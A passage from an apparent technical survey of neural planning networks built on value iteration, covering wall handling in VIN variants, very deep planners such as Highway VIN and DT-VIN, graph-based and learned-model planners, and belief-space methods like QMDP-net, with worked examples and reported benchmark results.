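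Other researchers leave the search to a classical algorithm and train a network to guide it. In *VikPath*, Wang, Xu and Al Faruque (2026) trained a transformer-based network to fill in hidden parts of obstacle maps, a task that requires no example routes. Its output scores each cell by the influence of nearby obstacles, and a version of A* uses the scores to prefer routes with more clearance and fewer sharp turns. The routes had 3.3% more clearance on average than those from other recent methods and took 87% less time to compute. The network affects the quality of the route, but reaching the goal on a new map depends on the search algorithm.

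## Why do these networks fail at walls and on long routes, and what repairs them?

The VIN did badly on crowded maps because its shared kernels cannot represent walls, and on very large maps because its fixed number of layers limits how far the goal's value can spread. Researchers first worked on these problems separately, but solving mazes with very long routes turned out to require fixing both.

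### How large must a wall's penalty be?

Suppose that γ = 0.9, reaching the goal earns 1 and all other moves earn nothing. The goal is two steps away behind a wall one cell thick, and the open route around the wall takes ten steps. The detour is worth 0.9^9 = 0.387, because the reward comes with the tenth move. In the latent MDP of a VIN, the agent can also walk through the wall. If entering the wall cell carries a penalty p, this short cut is worth 0.9 − p. The plan is correct only if the detour is worth more:

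0.387 > 0.9 − p, so p > 0.513

For a detour of 30 steps, worth 0.9^29 = 0.047, the penalty must exceed 0.853. A network trained only on detours of up to ten steps can reproduce the expert's moves with a penalty of 0.6, but it will then send the agent into the wall when the detour takes 30 steps. With discounting, a penalty above 0.9 keeps the agent out of this wall however long the detour is. Without discounting, if each step subtracts 0.01 from the return, the necessary penalty rises by 0.01 for every step added to the detour, without limit.

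A penalty large enough to block walls can also block open passages if the learned kernels are imprecise. Suppose the reward kernel for moving along a narrow corridor puts a weight of 0.05 on each of the two side walls. With a penalty of 0.6, each move then reduces the reward by 0.06. Over ten moves, the discounted reductions add up to 0.39, which cancels the whole value of a goal ten steps away.

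Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes of 15 × 15 cells with eight possible moves, then measured how well it distinguished walls from open space. In 24.6% of states, the network scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a legal move. The agent also often got stuck at a false peak in the values.

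Ishida and Henriques call the 24.6% an unacceptably high chance of collisions for a real robot. This somewhat overstates the risk, because a colliding move does no harm if it outranks only a step in the wrong direction and another legal move ranks first. The figure still shows that the values near walls are unreliable.

### Predicting which moves are available

Their own network, CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network), fails the same test in only 1.6% of states. It splits the transition probabilities into two parts. The motion kernel M(s′ − s | a) gives the probability of each displacement when nothing is in the way, and it is the same in every cell. The availability A(s, a), a number between 0 and 1, gives the probability that action a is possible in state s, and a small convolutional network predicts it from the map. An impossible action leads to a failure state:

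P(failure | s, a) = 1 − A(s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) = A(s, a) · M(s′ − s | a)

Let R_F be the reward for failure, a single learned number, and R(a, s′ − s) the reward for a successful move. The Bellman update becomes

Q(s, a) = (1 − A(s, a)) · R_F + A(s, a) · Σ M(s′ − s | a) [ R(a, s′ − s) + γV(s′) ]

If a wall blocks the move, A(s, a) is 0 and the action is worth R_F, whatever lies on the other side. In the example above, any negative R_F makes the agent take the detour, however long it is.

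CALVIN also has a "done" action, which the agent must choose at the target to finish the task. This action earns the goal's reward if it is available, and the term γV(s′) drops out because the run ends. The latent MDP therefore no longer rewards leaving the goal and re-entering it, unlike the shared kernels in the five-cell corridor.

The training data contain no labels for walls. The network computes the availability as

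A(s, a) = σ( z(s, a) − t(s) )

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network predicts both the score z and the threshold t. An extra loss trains z to predict the expert's action, so moves that experts never make in similar surroundings get low scores. Another extra loss trains the motion kernel on the displacements along the expert's route.

Ishida and Henriques compared the networks on new mazes. In some of them, the agent could see at most two cells away, so it had to explore, back out of dead ends and replan after every step. The table shows success rates (%), averaged over three training runs.

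| | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole maze visible | 77.5 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Only nearby cells visible | 1.7 | 11.3 | 92.2 |
| Only nearby cells visible, agent must turn | 15.2 | 28.5 | 93.7 |

All three networks in this table trained with a loss that gives more weight to steps close to the target. In the exploration task, about 90% of the data come from before the target is in view, and without the weighting CALVIN's success rate was only 48.0%. Removing the extra loss for availability lowered the 92.2% success rate to 84.1%, and removing the one for motion lowered it to 8.3%. No experiment removed the availability term but kept the "done" action, so the results do not show how much of the gain comes from modelling walls.

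The advantage shrank when the planners worked from camera images. In large simulated 3D mazes, CALVIN reached the target in 69.2% of runs, the VIN in 41.2% and the GPPN in 33.3%. All three relied on a component that places image features on a map using known camera positions and depths. When an ordinary convolutional network replaced this component, CALVIN's success rate fell to 8.6%, so on this task a good map mattered more than the choice of planner. Ishida and Henriques also had the planners search for a soda bottle using photographs a robot had taken in real homes and offices. In buildings not used for training, CALVIN succeeded 47.6% of the time and the VIN 45.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

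### Value propagation networks

Nardelli and colleagues had put the walls into the propagation of values three years earlier. Their value propagation network, VProp, computes three numbers between 0 and 1 for each cell i from the map: a reward r_in for entering the cell, a cost r_out for leaving it, and a propagation factor p. The planning layers have no weights of their own. Each one computes

v_new(i) = max( v(i), max over neighbours j of [ p(i) · v(j) + r_in(j) − r_out(i) ] )

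The factor p acts as a discount factor that varies from cell to cell. It can be close to 1 in open space and close to 0 in a wall, so a wall cell takes on almost no value from the goal behind it and passes almost none on.

VProp can still represent a wall in the old way, with a high cost and a high p, and training on small maps does not rule this out. Nardelli and colleagues therefore designed a second version, MVProp, that propagates only positive rewards. Its values start at the rewards r, and each layer computes

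v_new(i) = max( v(i), max over neighbours j of [ r(i) + p(i) · (v(j) − r(i)) ] )

The inner expression is a weighted average of the cell's own reward and its neighbour's value. In the wall example, let p be 0.9 in open cells and 0 in the wall, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The wall cell keeps the value 0, while the first cell of the detour gets 0.9^9 = 0.387. The agent moves to the neighbour with the highest value, so it takes the detour. It would do so even if the detour were 100 steps long, because the first cell would still have a value of about 0.00003.

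These networks were trained by reinforcement learning, with goals placed farther away as training progressed. On the 16 × 16 maps from the original VIN experiments, MVProp reached the goal in every test, VProp in 94.4% and a VIN in 63.6%. On 64 × 64 maps, the success rates were 100%, 53.2% and 4.0%, respectively. MVProp's routes were also as short as possible, so making penalties impossible worked better than relying on training to avoid them. In another test, with moving enemies, MVProp learned on 8 × 8 maps and then coped with 32 × 32 maps.

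This simple design assumes that every action leads with certainty to a known neighbouring cell. It also cannot represent a thin barrier between two open cells, because it has only a single p per cell, although the paper suggests an extension with a separate factor for each pair of neighbours. Randomly placed blocks covered 30% of each map's area, so the experiments tested planning on large maps more than along winding routes. Nardelli and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main remaining obstacle, because the number of layers has to grow with the length of the route.

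### Why adding layers did not help

If a network has K layers and three-by-three kernels, an agent more than K cells from the goal gets values that do not depend on where the goal is. The effect appears in experiments by Wang and colleagues on 15 × 15 mazes with four moves. The shallowest networks had 30 layers, and the VIN's success rate fell to zero on routes of more than 30 steps.

The obvious remedy is to add layers, which *Highway Value Iteration Networks* tested on 25 × 25 mazes. The agent can only move forward or turn 90 degrees, and each turn counts as a step, so a 60-step route covers fewer than 60 cells. The table shows success rates (%) by length of the shortest route. "Skip connections" refers to a VIN whose layers also pass their values directly to later layers, a standard aid for training deep networks.

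| Network | Layers | 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8 | 49.3 | 3.0 |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5 | 48.3 | 7.9 |
| VIN | 150 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIN | 300 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPPN | 30 | 99.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Skip connections | 60 | 97.9 | 63.0 | 17.5 |
| Skip connections | 300 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9 | 77.0 | 20.7 |
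| Highway VIN | 150 | 97.8 | 89.6 | 75.4 |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 90.1 |

The VIN with 150 layers fails even on short routes, which a VIN with 30 layers solves almost perfectly. It has enough layers for these routes, so the failure must come from training. The paper attributes it to gradients that vanish or explode over many layers. Values that grow from layer to layer are a likelier cause than vanishing gradients. If the weights in a kernel add up to 1.1, they can multiply the values by about 1.6 million over 150 layers. Vanishing gradients alone would not explain the failure on short routes, because the reward map enters every layer and the last few layers still supply a gradient for a nearby goal.

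Another measurement fits this explanation. The researchers counted how often each latent action had the highest value across all cells and layers. In the VIN with 60 layers, several actions had the highest value in different places, but with 300 layers, a single action had it almost everywhere. Growing values would have this effect, because the kernel with the largest sum of weights eventually produces the highest value in every cell, wherever the goal is. Training may also have failed for some other reason and left the kernels in this state.

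The GPPN trains well at any of these depths, but the 300-layer version does worse on long routes than the 30-layer version. So a network can have enough layers and train well without learning to use those layers for long-range planning.

### Planning on coarser maps

Another way to cover long distances is to plan on a coarser map first, as the hierarchical VIN of Tamar and colleagues does. At an eighth of the resolution, a route of 240 cells takes only 30 updates. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* mentions a robot navigation system, the Cognitive Mapper and Planner, that also plans hierarchically to handle larger buildings. This system keeps its map centred on the robot, so it has to shift and turn the map after every move, which gradually blurs the map.

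Coarse maps suit scattered obstacles much better than mazes. In a maze with walls and corridors one cell wide, almost every two-by-two block contains both wall and open space. When such a block becomes a single coarse cell, planning a route through it requires information about which sides are open. A VIN cannot use this information because its kernel is the same everywhere. A reward between those of wall and floor does not indicate whether a route can pass through the cell.

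### Highway VIN

*Highway Value Iteration Networks* keeps the full resolution and changes how values pass through the layers. The network consists of blocks, 30 of them for the 25 × 25 mazes. Each block starts with an ordinary VIN layer, whose output we can call V₁. Several exploration layers follow. They use the same kernels and rewards, but during training they pick an action at random in each cell instead of taking the maximum. If U₂, U₃ and so on are the values after each of these layers and U₁ = V₁, the output of the block is

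V_out = Σ over n of w_n · max(Uₙ, V₁)

The weights w_n add up to 1 and are larger for higher values. The weighted sum lets values and gradients skip the layers in between, as in other very deep networks.

The random actions spread the gradient over all the kernels during training. Without them, deep VINs select very few actions, and only those receive a gradient through the maximum. Random actions would normally make the plan worse, since a random walk rarely leads to the goal, but the maximum with V₁ discards any value that exploration has lowered. The underlying algorithm provably converges to the optimal values whichever actions the exploration layers take. After training, these layers take the best action, as other VIN layers do.

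Both parts are necessary. Without the maximum, success rates fell considerably, and without the random actions they fell on the 25 × 25 mazes. The table's results for skip connections also support this, because that network failed completely at 300 layers. The complete design's success rate on the longest routes rose from 20.7% with 60 layers to 90.1% with 300. The design adds hardly any weights to a VIN, but training with 300 layers took 15 GB of memory instead of 3.1 GB, and 9 hours instead of 7.5.

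It still uses one kernel for all cells. Wang and colleagues later tested it on 35 × 35 mazes, where the agent moves in four directions without turning. It succeeded on 90.7% of routes of up to 100 steps and 54.4% of routes of 200 to 300 steps.

### The dynamic transition VIN

Wang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Highway VIN, then combined great depth with kernels that differ from cell to cell. In their dynamic transition VIN (DT-VIN), layer n computes

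Vₙ(i, j) = max over a of Σ over u, v of T(i, j, a, u, v) · [ r(i + u, j + v) + Vₙ₋₁(i + u, j + v) ]

The kernel T differs from a VIN's only in that it also depends on the cell (i, j). A single convolutional layer computes T from the three-by-three patch of the map around each cell. With four actions this takes 4 × 3⁴ = 324 weights, compared with 36 for the shared kernels of a VIN. If there is a wall to the right of a cell, the layer can move the weight for the action "right" from the neighbouring cell to the cell itself. The agent then stays in place when it walks into the wall, as in the real maze, and no value passes through the wall.

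Cell-specific kernels had failed before, in the Hyper-VIN of Lee and colleagues. DT-VIN differs from it in two aids to training.

One repair is to apply a softmax to the kernel weights of each cell. This makes all the weights positive and keeps each action's weights from summing to more than 1. By the contraction argument, a layer then cannot increase the distance between two sets of values, and for the same reason gradients cannot grow as they pass backward through the layers. Without the softmax, the 600-layer network failed on every task because its gradients grew until the weights were no longer valid numbers.

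The softmax also lets the weights add up to almost exactly 1, which very long routes require. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal reward of 1 would have a value of about 10^−55 at a distance of 1,200 steps, which the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks would round to zero. But weights that add up to 1 leave no discounting, so the theorem that guarantees convergence no longer applies. A small penalty per step can still give shorter routes higher values.

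The other aid is a loss on intermediate layers, which Wang and colleagues call the adaptive highway loss. An ordinary VIN compares only the output of its last layer with the expert's move. DT-VIN also turns the values of earlier layers into moves and compares those, but only from the layer at which the goal's value can have reached the agent. If the expert's route has L steps, the loss is the average error over all layers n with

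n ≥ L and n a multiple of 10

For a route of 40 steps in a 600-layer network, the training loss applies to layers 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 600, 57 layers in all. The gradient from layer 40 crosses only 40 layers. Because the later layers must also give the right move, training discourages further updates that would spoil a finished plan. After training, only the last layer chooses the move, since the length of a new route is unknown.

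Training used 25,000 mazes of each size. The table shows success rates (%) on new mazes, with the best depth for each network.

| | 35 × 35: 1–100 steps | 35 × 35: 100–200 | 35 × 35: 200–300 | 100 × 100: 1–600 steps | 100 × 100: 600–1,200 | 100 × 100: 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.41 | 0 | 0 | 45.05 | 0 | 0 |
| GPPN | 95.71 | 0.39 | 0 | 75.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway VIN | 90.67 | 65.50 | 54.40 | 69.12 | 0 | 0 |
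| DT-VIN | 100.00 | 99.99 | 99.77 | 99.98 | 99.56 | 88.65 |

On the largest mazes, DT-VIN used 5,000 layers and reached the goal in 88.65% of cases where the shortest route took 1,200 to 1,800 steps. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring move repeats that move whenever it returns to a cell, so one wrong move can trap it in a loop. If errors were independent and a typical route had 1,500 moves, this success rate would correspond to one fatal error in about 12,000 moves. DT-VIN also found the shortest route nearly as often as it found any route, whereas Highway VIN often took detours.

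The other three networks' zeros on the longest routes in the 100 × 100 mazes are of limited use for comparison, because all three did best with 600 layers, and that many layers with three-by-three kernels cannot carry a value farther than 600 cells. The VIN and Highway VIN did no better with 5,000 layers, and the GPPN needed too much memory to be tested at that depth. The 35 × 35 mazes allow a fairer comparison because 600 layers are enough for every route there, and DT-VIN's lead is just as clear.

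### Which changes mattered

Wang and colleagues ablated DT-VIN on the 35 × 35 mazes, using 600 layers except when they varied the depth. Going back to one kernel shared by all cells sharply lowered the success rate. This comparison may somewhat overstate the shared kernel's weakness, because that version kept the loss on intermediate layers, and they say this loss harms a network whose latent MDP is too simple.

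Extra layers helped on long routes, as value iteration predicts. On routes of 200 steps, 300 layers did much better than 100, and on routes of 300 steps, 600 layers did much better than 300. The VIN and the GPPN showed no such clear gain from extra layers.

Removing the loss on intermediate layers made the results worse, and applying it to every layer regardless of the route's length made them worse still. The network can only guess the expert's move in a layer that the goal's value has not yet reached, and training it to guess well conflicts with training it to pass values on. The method therefore needs the condition n ≥ L.

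### What the depth costs

The condition also requires knowing the length of the shortest route for every training example. An expert's demonstration gives this length if the expert takes the shortest route, but reinforcement learning has no expert. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating the length during training.

DT-VIN needs a lot of memory and computation. Training a 600-layer DT-VIN on 35 × 35 mazes took 53.3 GB of memory and 12.1 hours on a data-centre GPU, compared with 4.2 GB and 8.4 hours for a VIN. A 5,000-layer network on a 100 × 100 maze performs about 68 times as many cell updates per plan as the 600-layer one. Implicit differentiation would save memory, but it needs the iteration to converge, and DT-VIN works at or near the limit of its convergence condition.

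Dijkstra's algorithm, which Wang and colleagues used to measure the routes, solves all these mazes exactly. It settles up to 10,000 cells, once each. DT-VIN updates every cell 5,000 times, for up to 50 million updates in all, and still fails on about one in nine of the longest routes. The mazes are useful for testing whether a network can learn long-range planning, but Dijkstra's algorithm is the better choice for solving them.

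Wang and colleagues also tested 35 × 35 mazes from the video game Doom, where a separate network first had to predict the map from first-person images. DT-VIN did better than the other three networks at every route length. However, the experiment did not include Dijkstra's algorithm, which could have run on the same predicted map. The version of the paper published in 2025 adds tasks in continuous control and lunar rover navigation.

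## How can value iteration be built in when the world is not a known grid?

The planners described so far work on a grid whose cells and neighbours the designer fixed in advance. Many problems have no such grid. Road junctions have different numbers of exits, a video game has too many possible screens to list, and a robot in an unfamiliar building has no map. Value iteration still needs states and connections between them, so the network has to get these in some other way.

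### Message passing on graphs

A graph consists of nodes, such as road junctions, and edges that connect some of them. For each action, the Bellman update at a node combines the values of the nodes that the action can reach, then takes the maximum over actions. A graph neural network (GNN) has the same structure, because each node combines "messages" computed from its neighbours and uses the result to update its own numbers. On a grid, where all cells have neighbours in the same relative positions, this message passing is a convolution.

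A VIN's kernel has one weight for each neighbouring position, which does not work if neighbours can lie at any angle and distance. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Value Iteration Networks*, replace the array of weights with a function K of relative position. One update of their network, GVIN, is

q_a(i) = Σ over j of A(i, j) · K_a(x_j − x_i) · [ r(j) + γv(j) ]

v_new(i) = max over a of q_a(i)

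Here x_i is the position of node i, and A(i, j) is 0 if no edge connects i and j. A missing edge blocks values completely, so GVIN doesn't need to learn penalties for walls. Because K depends only on relative position, the network can apply K to graphs that weren't in its training data, but it needs the complete graph as input.

Niu and colleagues tested three kinds of function. The directional kernel is a weighted sum of terms of the form

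((1 + cos(θ − θ₀)) / 2)^t

where θ is the direction of the edge and θ₀ a reference direction. The exponent t sets how closely the two must agree. With eight evenly spaced reference directions, an edge can be up to 22.5 degrees from the nearest one. It then gets a weight of 0.46 if t = 20 but only 0.02 if t = 100, which explains why a high t helped on grids and hurt on irregular graphs. The spatial kernel also requires the edge to have roughly a given length. The embedding kernel leaves the choice to training, by feeding the difference in coordinates into a small neural network.

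In GVIN, the agent moves to the neighbouring node with the highest value. GVIN has no final layer with a fixed list of moves, because the number of neighbours varies from node to node. The table shows results on new graphs with 100 randomly placed nodes, after 40 updates.

| Kernel | Training | Moves matching the shortest path (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | Imitation, 100 nodes | 41.5 | 65.3 |
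| Spatial | Imitation, 100 nodes | 57.9 | 97.2 |
| Embedding | Imitation, 100 nodes | 58.9 | 97.3 |
| Embedding | Imitation, 10 nodes | 56.1 | 6.7 |
| Embedding | Reinforcement, 10 nodes | 50.9 | 100 |

The last two rows differ only in the training method. The gap probably arises because imitation on tiny graphs only requires ranking moves correctly near the goal, while this form of reinforcement learning fits the values to the discounted rewards the agent collected. Those values fall steadily with distance, and that pattern carries over to larger graphs. However, the network trained by reinforcement learning took longer routes than the one trained by imitation on 100 nodes. An ordinary VIN given a picture of each graph succeeded only 10.3% of the time, but it had trained on mazes and never on such pictures.

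The reinforcement method, episodic Q-learning, changes the weights only after a complete run, so the plan stays the same while the agent follows it. It also raised an ordinary VIN's success rate on 16 × 16 mazes to 98.7%, from the 82.5% that Tamar and colleagues had reported. This suggests that the training method caused at least part of the VIN's earlier weakness in reinforcement learning.

GVIN's hardest test used a highway map of Minnesota with 2,642 junctions and a street map of New York with 5,069. The networks had trained on graphs of 10 or 100 nodes and ran 200 updates on these maps. They reached the goal in all 1,000 trials on each map, by routes somewhat longer than the shortest ones. A* finds the shortest routes when the graph is given, so the result matters mainly as evidence that a learned update can work on graphs much larger than those it was trained on.

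### Growing a graph around the current state

Nobody can supply the graph for a game played from screen images. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (Deac, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) introduces XLVIN, a network that builds a small graph before each decision.

First, an encoder turns the observation s into a list of numbers z(s), called an embedding. In the simpler control tasks it has 50 entries. A transition model T then predicts how each action a would shift the embedding, so that z(s) + T(z(s), a) is close to the embedding of the next state s′. The training loss for the two parts is

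d(z(s) + T(z(s), a), z(s′)) + max(0, ξ − d(z(s̃), z(s′)))

where d measures distance and s̃ is another state picked at random. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes embeddings of different states that lie closer together than ξ. Without it, the encoder could give every state the same embedding and make every prediction trivially correct.

Applying T once for each action gives the neighbours of the current state, and applying it to each of those gives their neighbours. With four actions and three levels, the tree contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predicted states. With 18 actions, two levels contain 18 + 324 = 342.

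A GNN called the executor then passes messages through this tree. Deac and colleagues trained it beforehand on decision problems with 20 states and eight actions, where each action leads to a randomly chosen state and earns a random reward. They ran exact value iteration on these problems and trained the GNN to predict the values after each update from the values before it. During this training, the GNN turned values into vectors, processed the vectors and turned them back into values. XLVIN keeps only the part that processes the vectors and holds its weights fixed. A final layer takes the current state's embedding before and after this processing and gives a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning trains every part of the network except the executor.

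Deac and colleagues used trees of only one to three levels in their main experiments and found no gain beyond four. The executor therefore cannot carry a reward back from a distant goal, so the embeddings must already contain information about the more distant future. A test on 8 × 8 mazes supports this. A linear formula applied to the embeddings explained about 85% of the variation in the true optimal values before the executor ran and almost all of it afterwards.

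### The algorithmic bottleneck

Some earlier planners, such as ATreeC, also grow a tree with a learned model, but they predict a single number for each reward and value and run a backup similar to value iteration on those numbers. Deac and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck. Even a correct planning step can give a bad plan, because all the network's information about a state has to pass through one number that may be wrong.

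Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse. Suppose a state has eight actions that are all truly worth 0, and the network predicts either 0.2 or −0.2 for each, with equal probability. The largest of the eight predictions is almost always 0.2, so the planner will then prefer this worthless state to one whose value is known to be 0.15. Such errors are common early in training, when the agent has seen few rewards.

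XLVIN passes whole vectors through the planning steps instead. If 50 entries carried the same information with independent errors, averaging them would reduce the error about sevenfold. Real embeddings are less redundant and their errors are rarely independent, but later layers can still learn to rely on the more dependable entries. The final layer also receives the original embedding, so it can partly ignore a bad plan.

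To test the idea, Deac and colleagues added random noise to the numbers in exact value iteration and to the executor's vectors. Without noise, value iteration was better, but as the noise increased, the executor soon chose the right action more often. The comparison is not quite even, because the same amount of noise affects the executor less if its vectors have large entries.

The main experiments give better evidence because the ATreeC agent differed from XLVIN only in its executor. A second comparison agent used the same reinforcement-learning method, PPO, but had no planner. The table shows mean scores over five training runs, and higher is better.

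| Task | Training data | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 10 runs | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 100 runs | −500 | −500 | −353.1 |
| MountainCar (rock a car up a hill) | 100 runs | −200 | −200 | −185.6 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 250 runs | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

CartPole's highest possible score is 200, so XLVIN nearly mastered it from ten runs. In Acrobot and MountainCar, the other two agents got the lowest possible score. XLVIN's MountainCar score of −185.6 means the car usually took almost the full 200 steps or failed, although Deac and colleagues say XLVIN can solve both tasks. Training the executor on graphs that crudely imitate CartPole, instead of random ones, raised XLVIN's scores to −168.9 in MountainCar and −245.4 in Acrobot.

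On four Atari games with a million observed steps each, XLVIN learned faster than ATreeC in the first half of training. PPO without a planner caught up on Enduro. XLVIN's advantage is therefore mostly in learning from little data. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) cautions that the bottleneck returns if the fixed executor uses only a few entries of its input vectors.

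XLVIN also handles random transitions poorly. Its transition model predicts the average embedding of the possible next states, and that average may not correspond to any state. For example, if a car might swerve left or right around a pillar, the average of the two positions is inside the pillar.

Continuous actions, such as a motor's force, pose another difficulty because the tree needs a separate branch for each action. In *Continuous Neural Algorithmic Planners*, He, Veličković and colleagues (2022) divide each action's range into bins. Ten bins for each of six joints would give a million combinations, so for complex robots their planner samples a few. On a version of MountainCar with continuous force, the planner scored 63.4 with ten bins and 100 training runs, against −5.0 for PPO, although results varied widely between training runs. One planning step worked better than several. He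 and colleagues suggest that errors build up when the transition model runs on its own predictions, and that deeper trees may need more data.

### Planning without knowing the state

In all these problems, the agent's observation was enough to determine the state. A robot that only senses the walls next to it may be in any of several similar corridors. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this situation by adding the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives a probability for each state, and updates it after every step:

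b_new(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all previous states s and updates the belief to account for how the action moves the robot. O then raises the probability of states that fit the observation, and η makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The belief contains everything the agent needs to choose well, so we can treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP. But even two possible positions allow infinitely many beliefs. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that exact planning over beliefs is undecidable with no limit on the number of steps and PSPACE-hard with one, which almost certainly rules out a fast general method.

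A much simpler approximation, called QMDP, runs ordinary value iteration as if the state were visible and averages the action values over the belief:

q(a) = Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Opening the correct door earns 10, opening the wrong one costs 10, and either ends the run. The robot can also look through a window, which costs 1 and reveals the parcel, or wait for free. With γ = 0.9, the action values are

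| Action | Parcel on the left | Parcel on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Open the right door | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Look | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 9 |

QMDP chooses to wait because the value of each action is computed as if the robot will know the answer one step later. Waiting reveals nothing, so QMDP waits at every step and earns nothing, while the true value of looking first is 8.

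*QMDP-Net* builds the belief update and QMDP into one network. On a grid, the belief update is a convolution followed by a multiplication, and the planner is close to a VIN. Training adjusts the transition, observation and reward models to reproduce an expert's actions, which can compensate for QMDP's false assumption. If the learned model includes an incorrect penalty of 2 for waiting, the value of waiting in the example drops to 7 and the robot looks through the window, as it should.

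The table shows success rates (%) in new environments. In the grids and mazes, the robot is given a map but not its location. The "recurrent network" combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and has no built-in planner.

| Task | QMDP with the true model | QMDP-net | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 grid | 97.6 | 98.6 | 19.4 |
| 29 × 29 maze | 63.2 | 98.0 | 9.2 |
| Hallway2, designed to defeat QMDP | 37.3 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
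| Grasping an object by touch | 98.3 | 99.6 | 94.1* |

*For grasping, the figure is for a simpler recurrent network; the one with an LSTM scored 92.8.

On mazes, the network did far better than QMDP, the expert it learned from. However, it trained only on QMDP's successful runs, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers included the failures. They also changed the maze rewards by hand, making the penalty for staying put 50 times as large and the penalty for turning right ten times as large. This raised ordinary QMDP's success rate from 63.2% to 93.0%, which confirms that an incorrect model can improve a planner that otherwise waits for information it will never get. But changing the rewards cannot make QMDP weigh the benefit of information in general, and a penalty that suits one set of tasks may be wrong for another.

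When all training and test runs used the same grid, the recurrent network succeeded 98.4% of the time, so the planner matters mostly in new environments. QMDP-net also transferred from 30 × 30 grids to a 100 × 101 map of a real laboratory. It succeeded there 40.8% of the time with the 90 updates used in training, and 94.4% of the time with 450 updates. In two of the four buildings tested, 450 updates did slightly worse than 180, perhaps because the learned model suits a particular planning depth.

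### Robots that build a map or a memory

QMDP-net has a map but not a position. The robot in Gupta, Tolani and colleagues (2017), *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation*, has the opposite problem: it knows exactly how far it has moved but has no map of the building. This is the planner mentioned earlier whose map stays centred on the robot. At each step, a network converts the camera image into an estimate f′ of the surroundings, seen from above, and a confidence c′ for each cell. It combines them with the old map f and its confidence c:

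f_new = (c · f + c′ · f′) / (c + c′)

c_new = c + c′

The old and new estimates are averaged, weighted by confidence, so an old estimate of 0.2 with confidence 1 and a new one of 0.8 with confidence 3 give 0.65 with confidence 4. A hierarchical VIN plans on this map, and the robot replans after every step. The training data contain the best actions but no correct maps, so the network learns to put whatever helps the planner into the map. The planner is also trained on incomplete maps, so it can learn where exploring is worthwhile.

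Imitation learning usually performs poorly after a wrong move. Gupta and colleagues reduced this weakness by having the expert label the positions that the network itself reached. In simulations of a building not used for training, the robot reached 80.0% of its goals using colour images, compared with 69.5% for an LSTM without a map. With depth images, which give the distance to each surface, the two were nearly equal, at 89.3% and 88.5%.

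With depth images, a conventional system that reconstructs the geometry and then finds the shortest path did slightly better than the network, succeeding in 90.7% of a smaller set of tests against 88.7%. With colour images it succeeded in only 17.7%, against the network's 80.6%, because it missed blank walls and marked obstacles where there were none. Learning the map therefore helped most when the geometry was hard to recover from the sensor data. On a real robot, the network, trained entirely in simulation, succeeded in 34 of 50 runs. Ten of the 16 failures involved hitting or tripping over something. The assumption that the robot's movement is known perfectly is a more basic limitation, because wheels slip and the errors accumulate in the map.

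A robot can also remember where it has been without building a map. In *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017) run a VIN on the part of the world in view and pass its values to a recurrent network that reads and writes an external memory. The robot needs memory in a dead-end tunnel, where the view is the same on the way in and out but the correct moves are opposite. After training on tunnels 20 cells long, the network explored tunnels of up to 330 cells and came back out. A version with the memory but without the VIN always turned around after about 20 cells. On 32 × 32 grids with a limited view, the full network reached 85.9% of its goals, compared with 73.4% when an LSTM replaced the external memory.

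Niu and colleagues present GVIN's 97.3% on 100-node graphs as an improvement on the 89.4% that Khan and colleagues' network achieved on 36-node graphs. But GVIN receives the complete graph, while Khan and colleagues' agent sees only the edges at its current node.

Recent navigation systems often predict future views instead of running value iteration on a map. *VISTAv2* (2025) turns short sequences of predicted views into a map of values around the robot. *NavWAM* (2026) trains one network to predict future observations, progress towards the goal and actions. It did better than systems that search for actions with a separate world model, though its real-world test had only 24 runs.

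### Neural Value Iteration

QMDP-net saves computation by ignoring the value of information. You, Çakır and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Value Iteration*, keep the proper Bellman update for beliefs and use neural networks to store the values. In the update

V_new(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

the sum runs over observations o, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The value of looking is now higher than that of waiting because looking changes the belief.

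The method relies on a classical result about plans that say what to do first and how to continue after each possible observation. Let α(s) be the value of following one such plan from state s. An agent that is unsure of its state can expect the average of α over its belief, and it should follow the plan with the highest average:

V(b) = max over α of Σ b(s) α(s)

In the door example, opening the left door has α = (10, −10), opening the right door has (−10, 10), and looking before opening has (8, 8). If the parcel is on the left with probability p, opening the left door is worth 20p − 10. This is more than the 8 from looking first only if p is above 0.9, so only then should the robot open the left door without looking. QMDP goes wrong because it picks the best continuation separately for each state, as if the robot could already tell the states apart.

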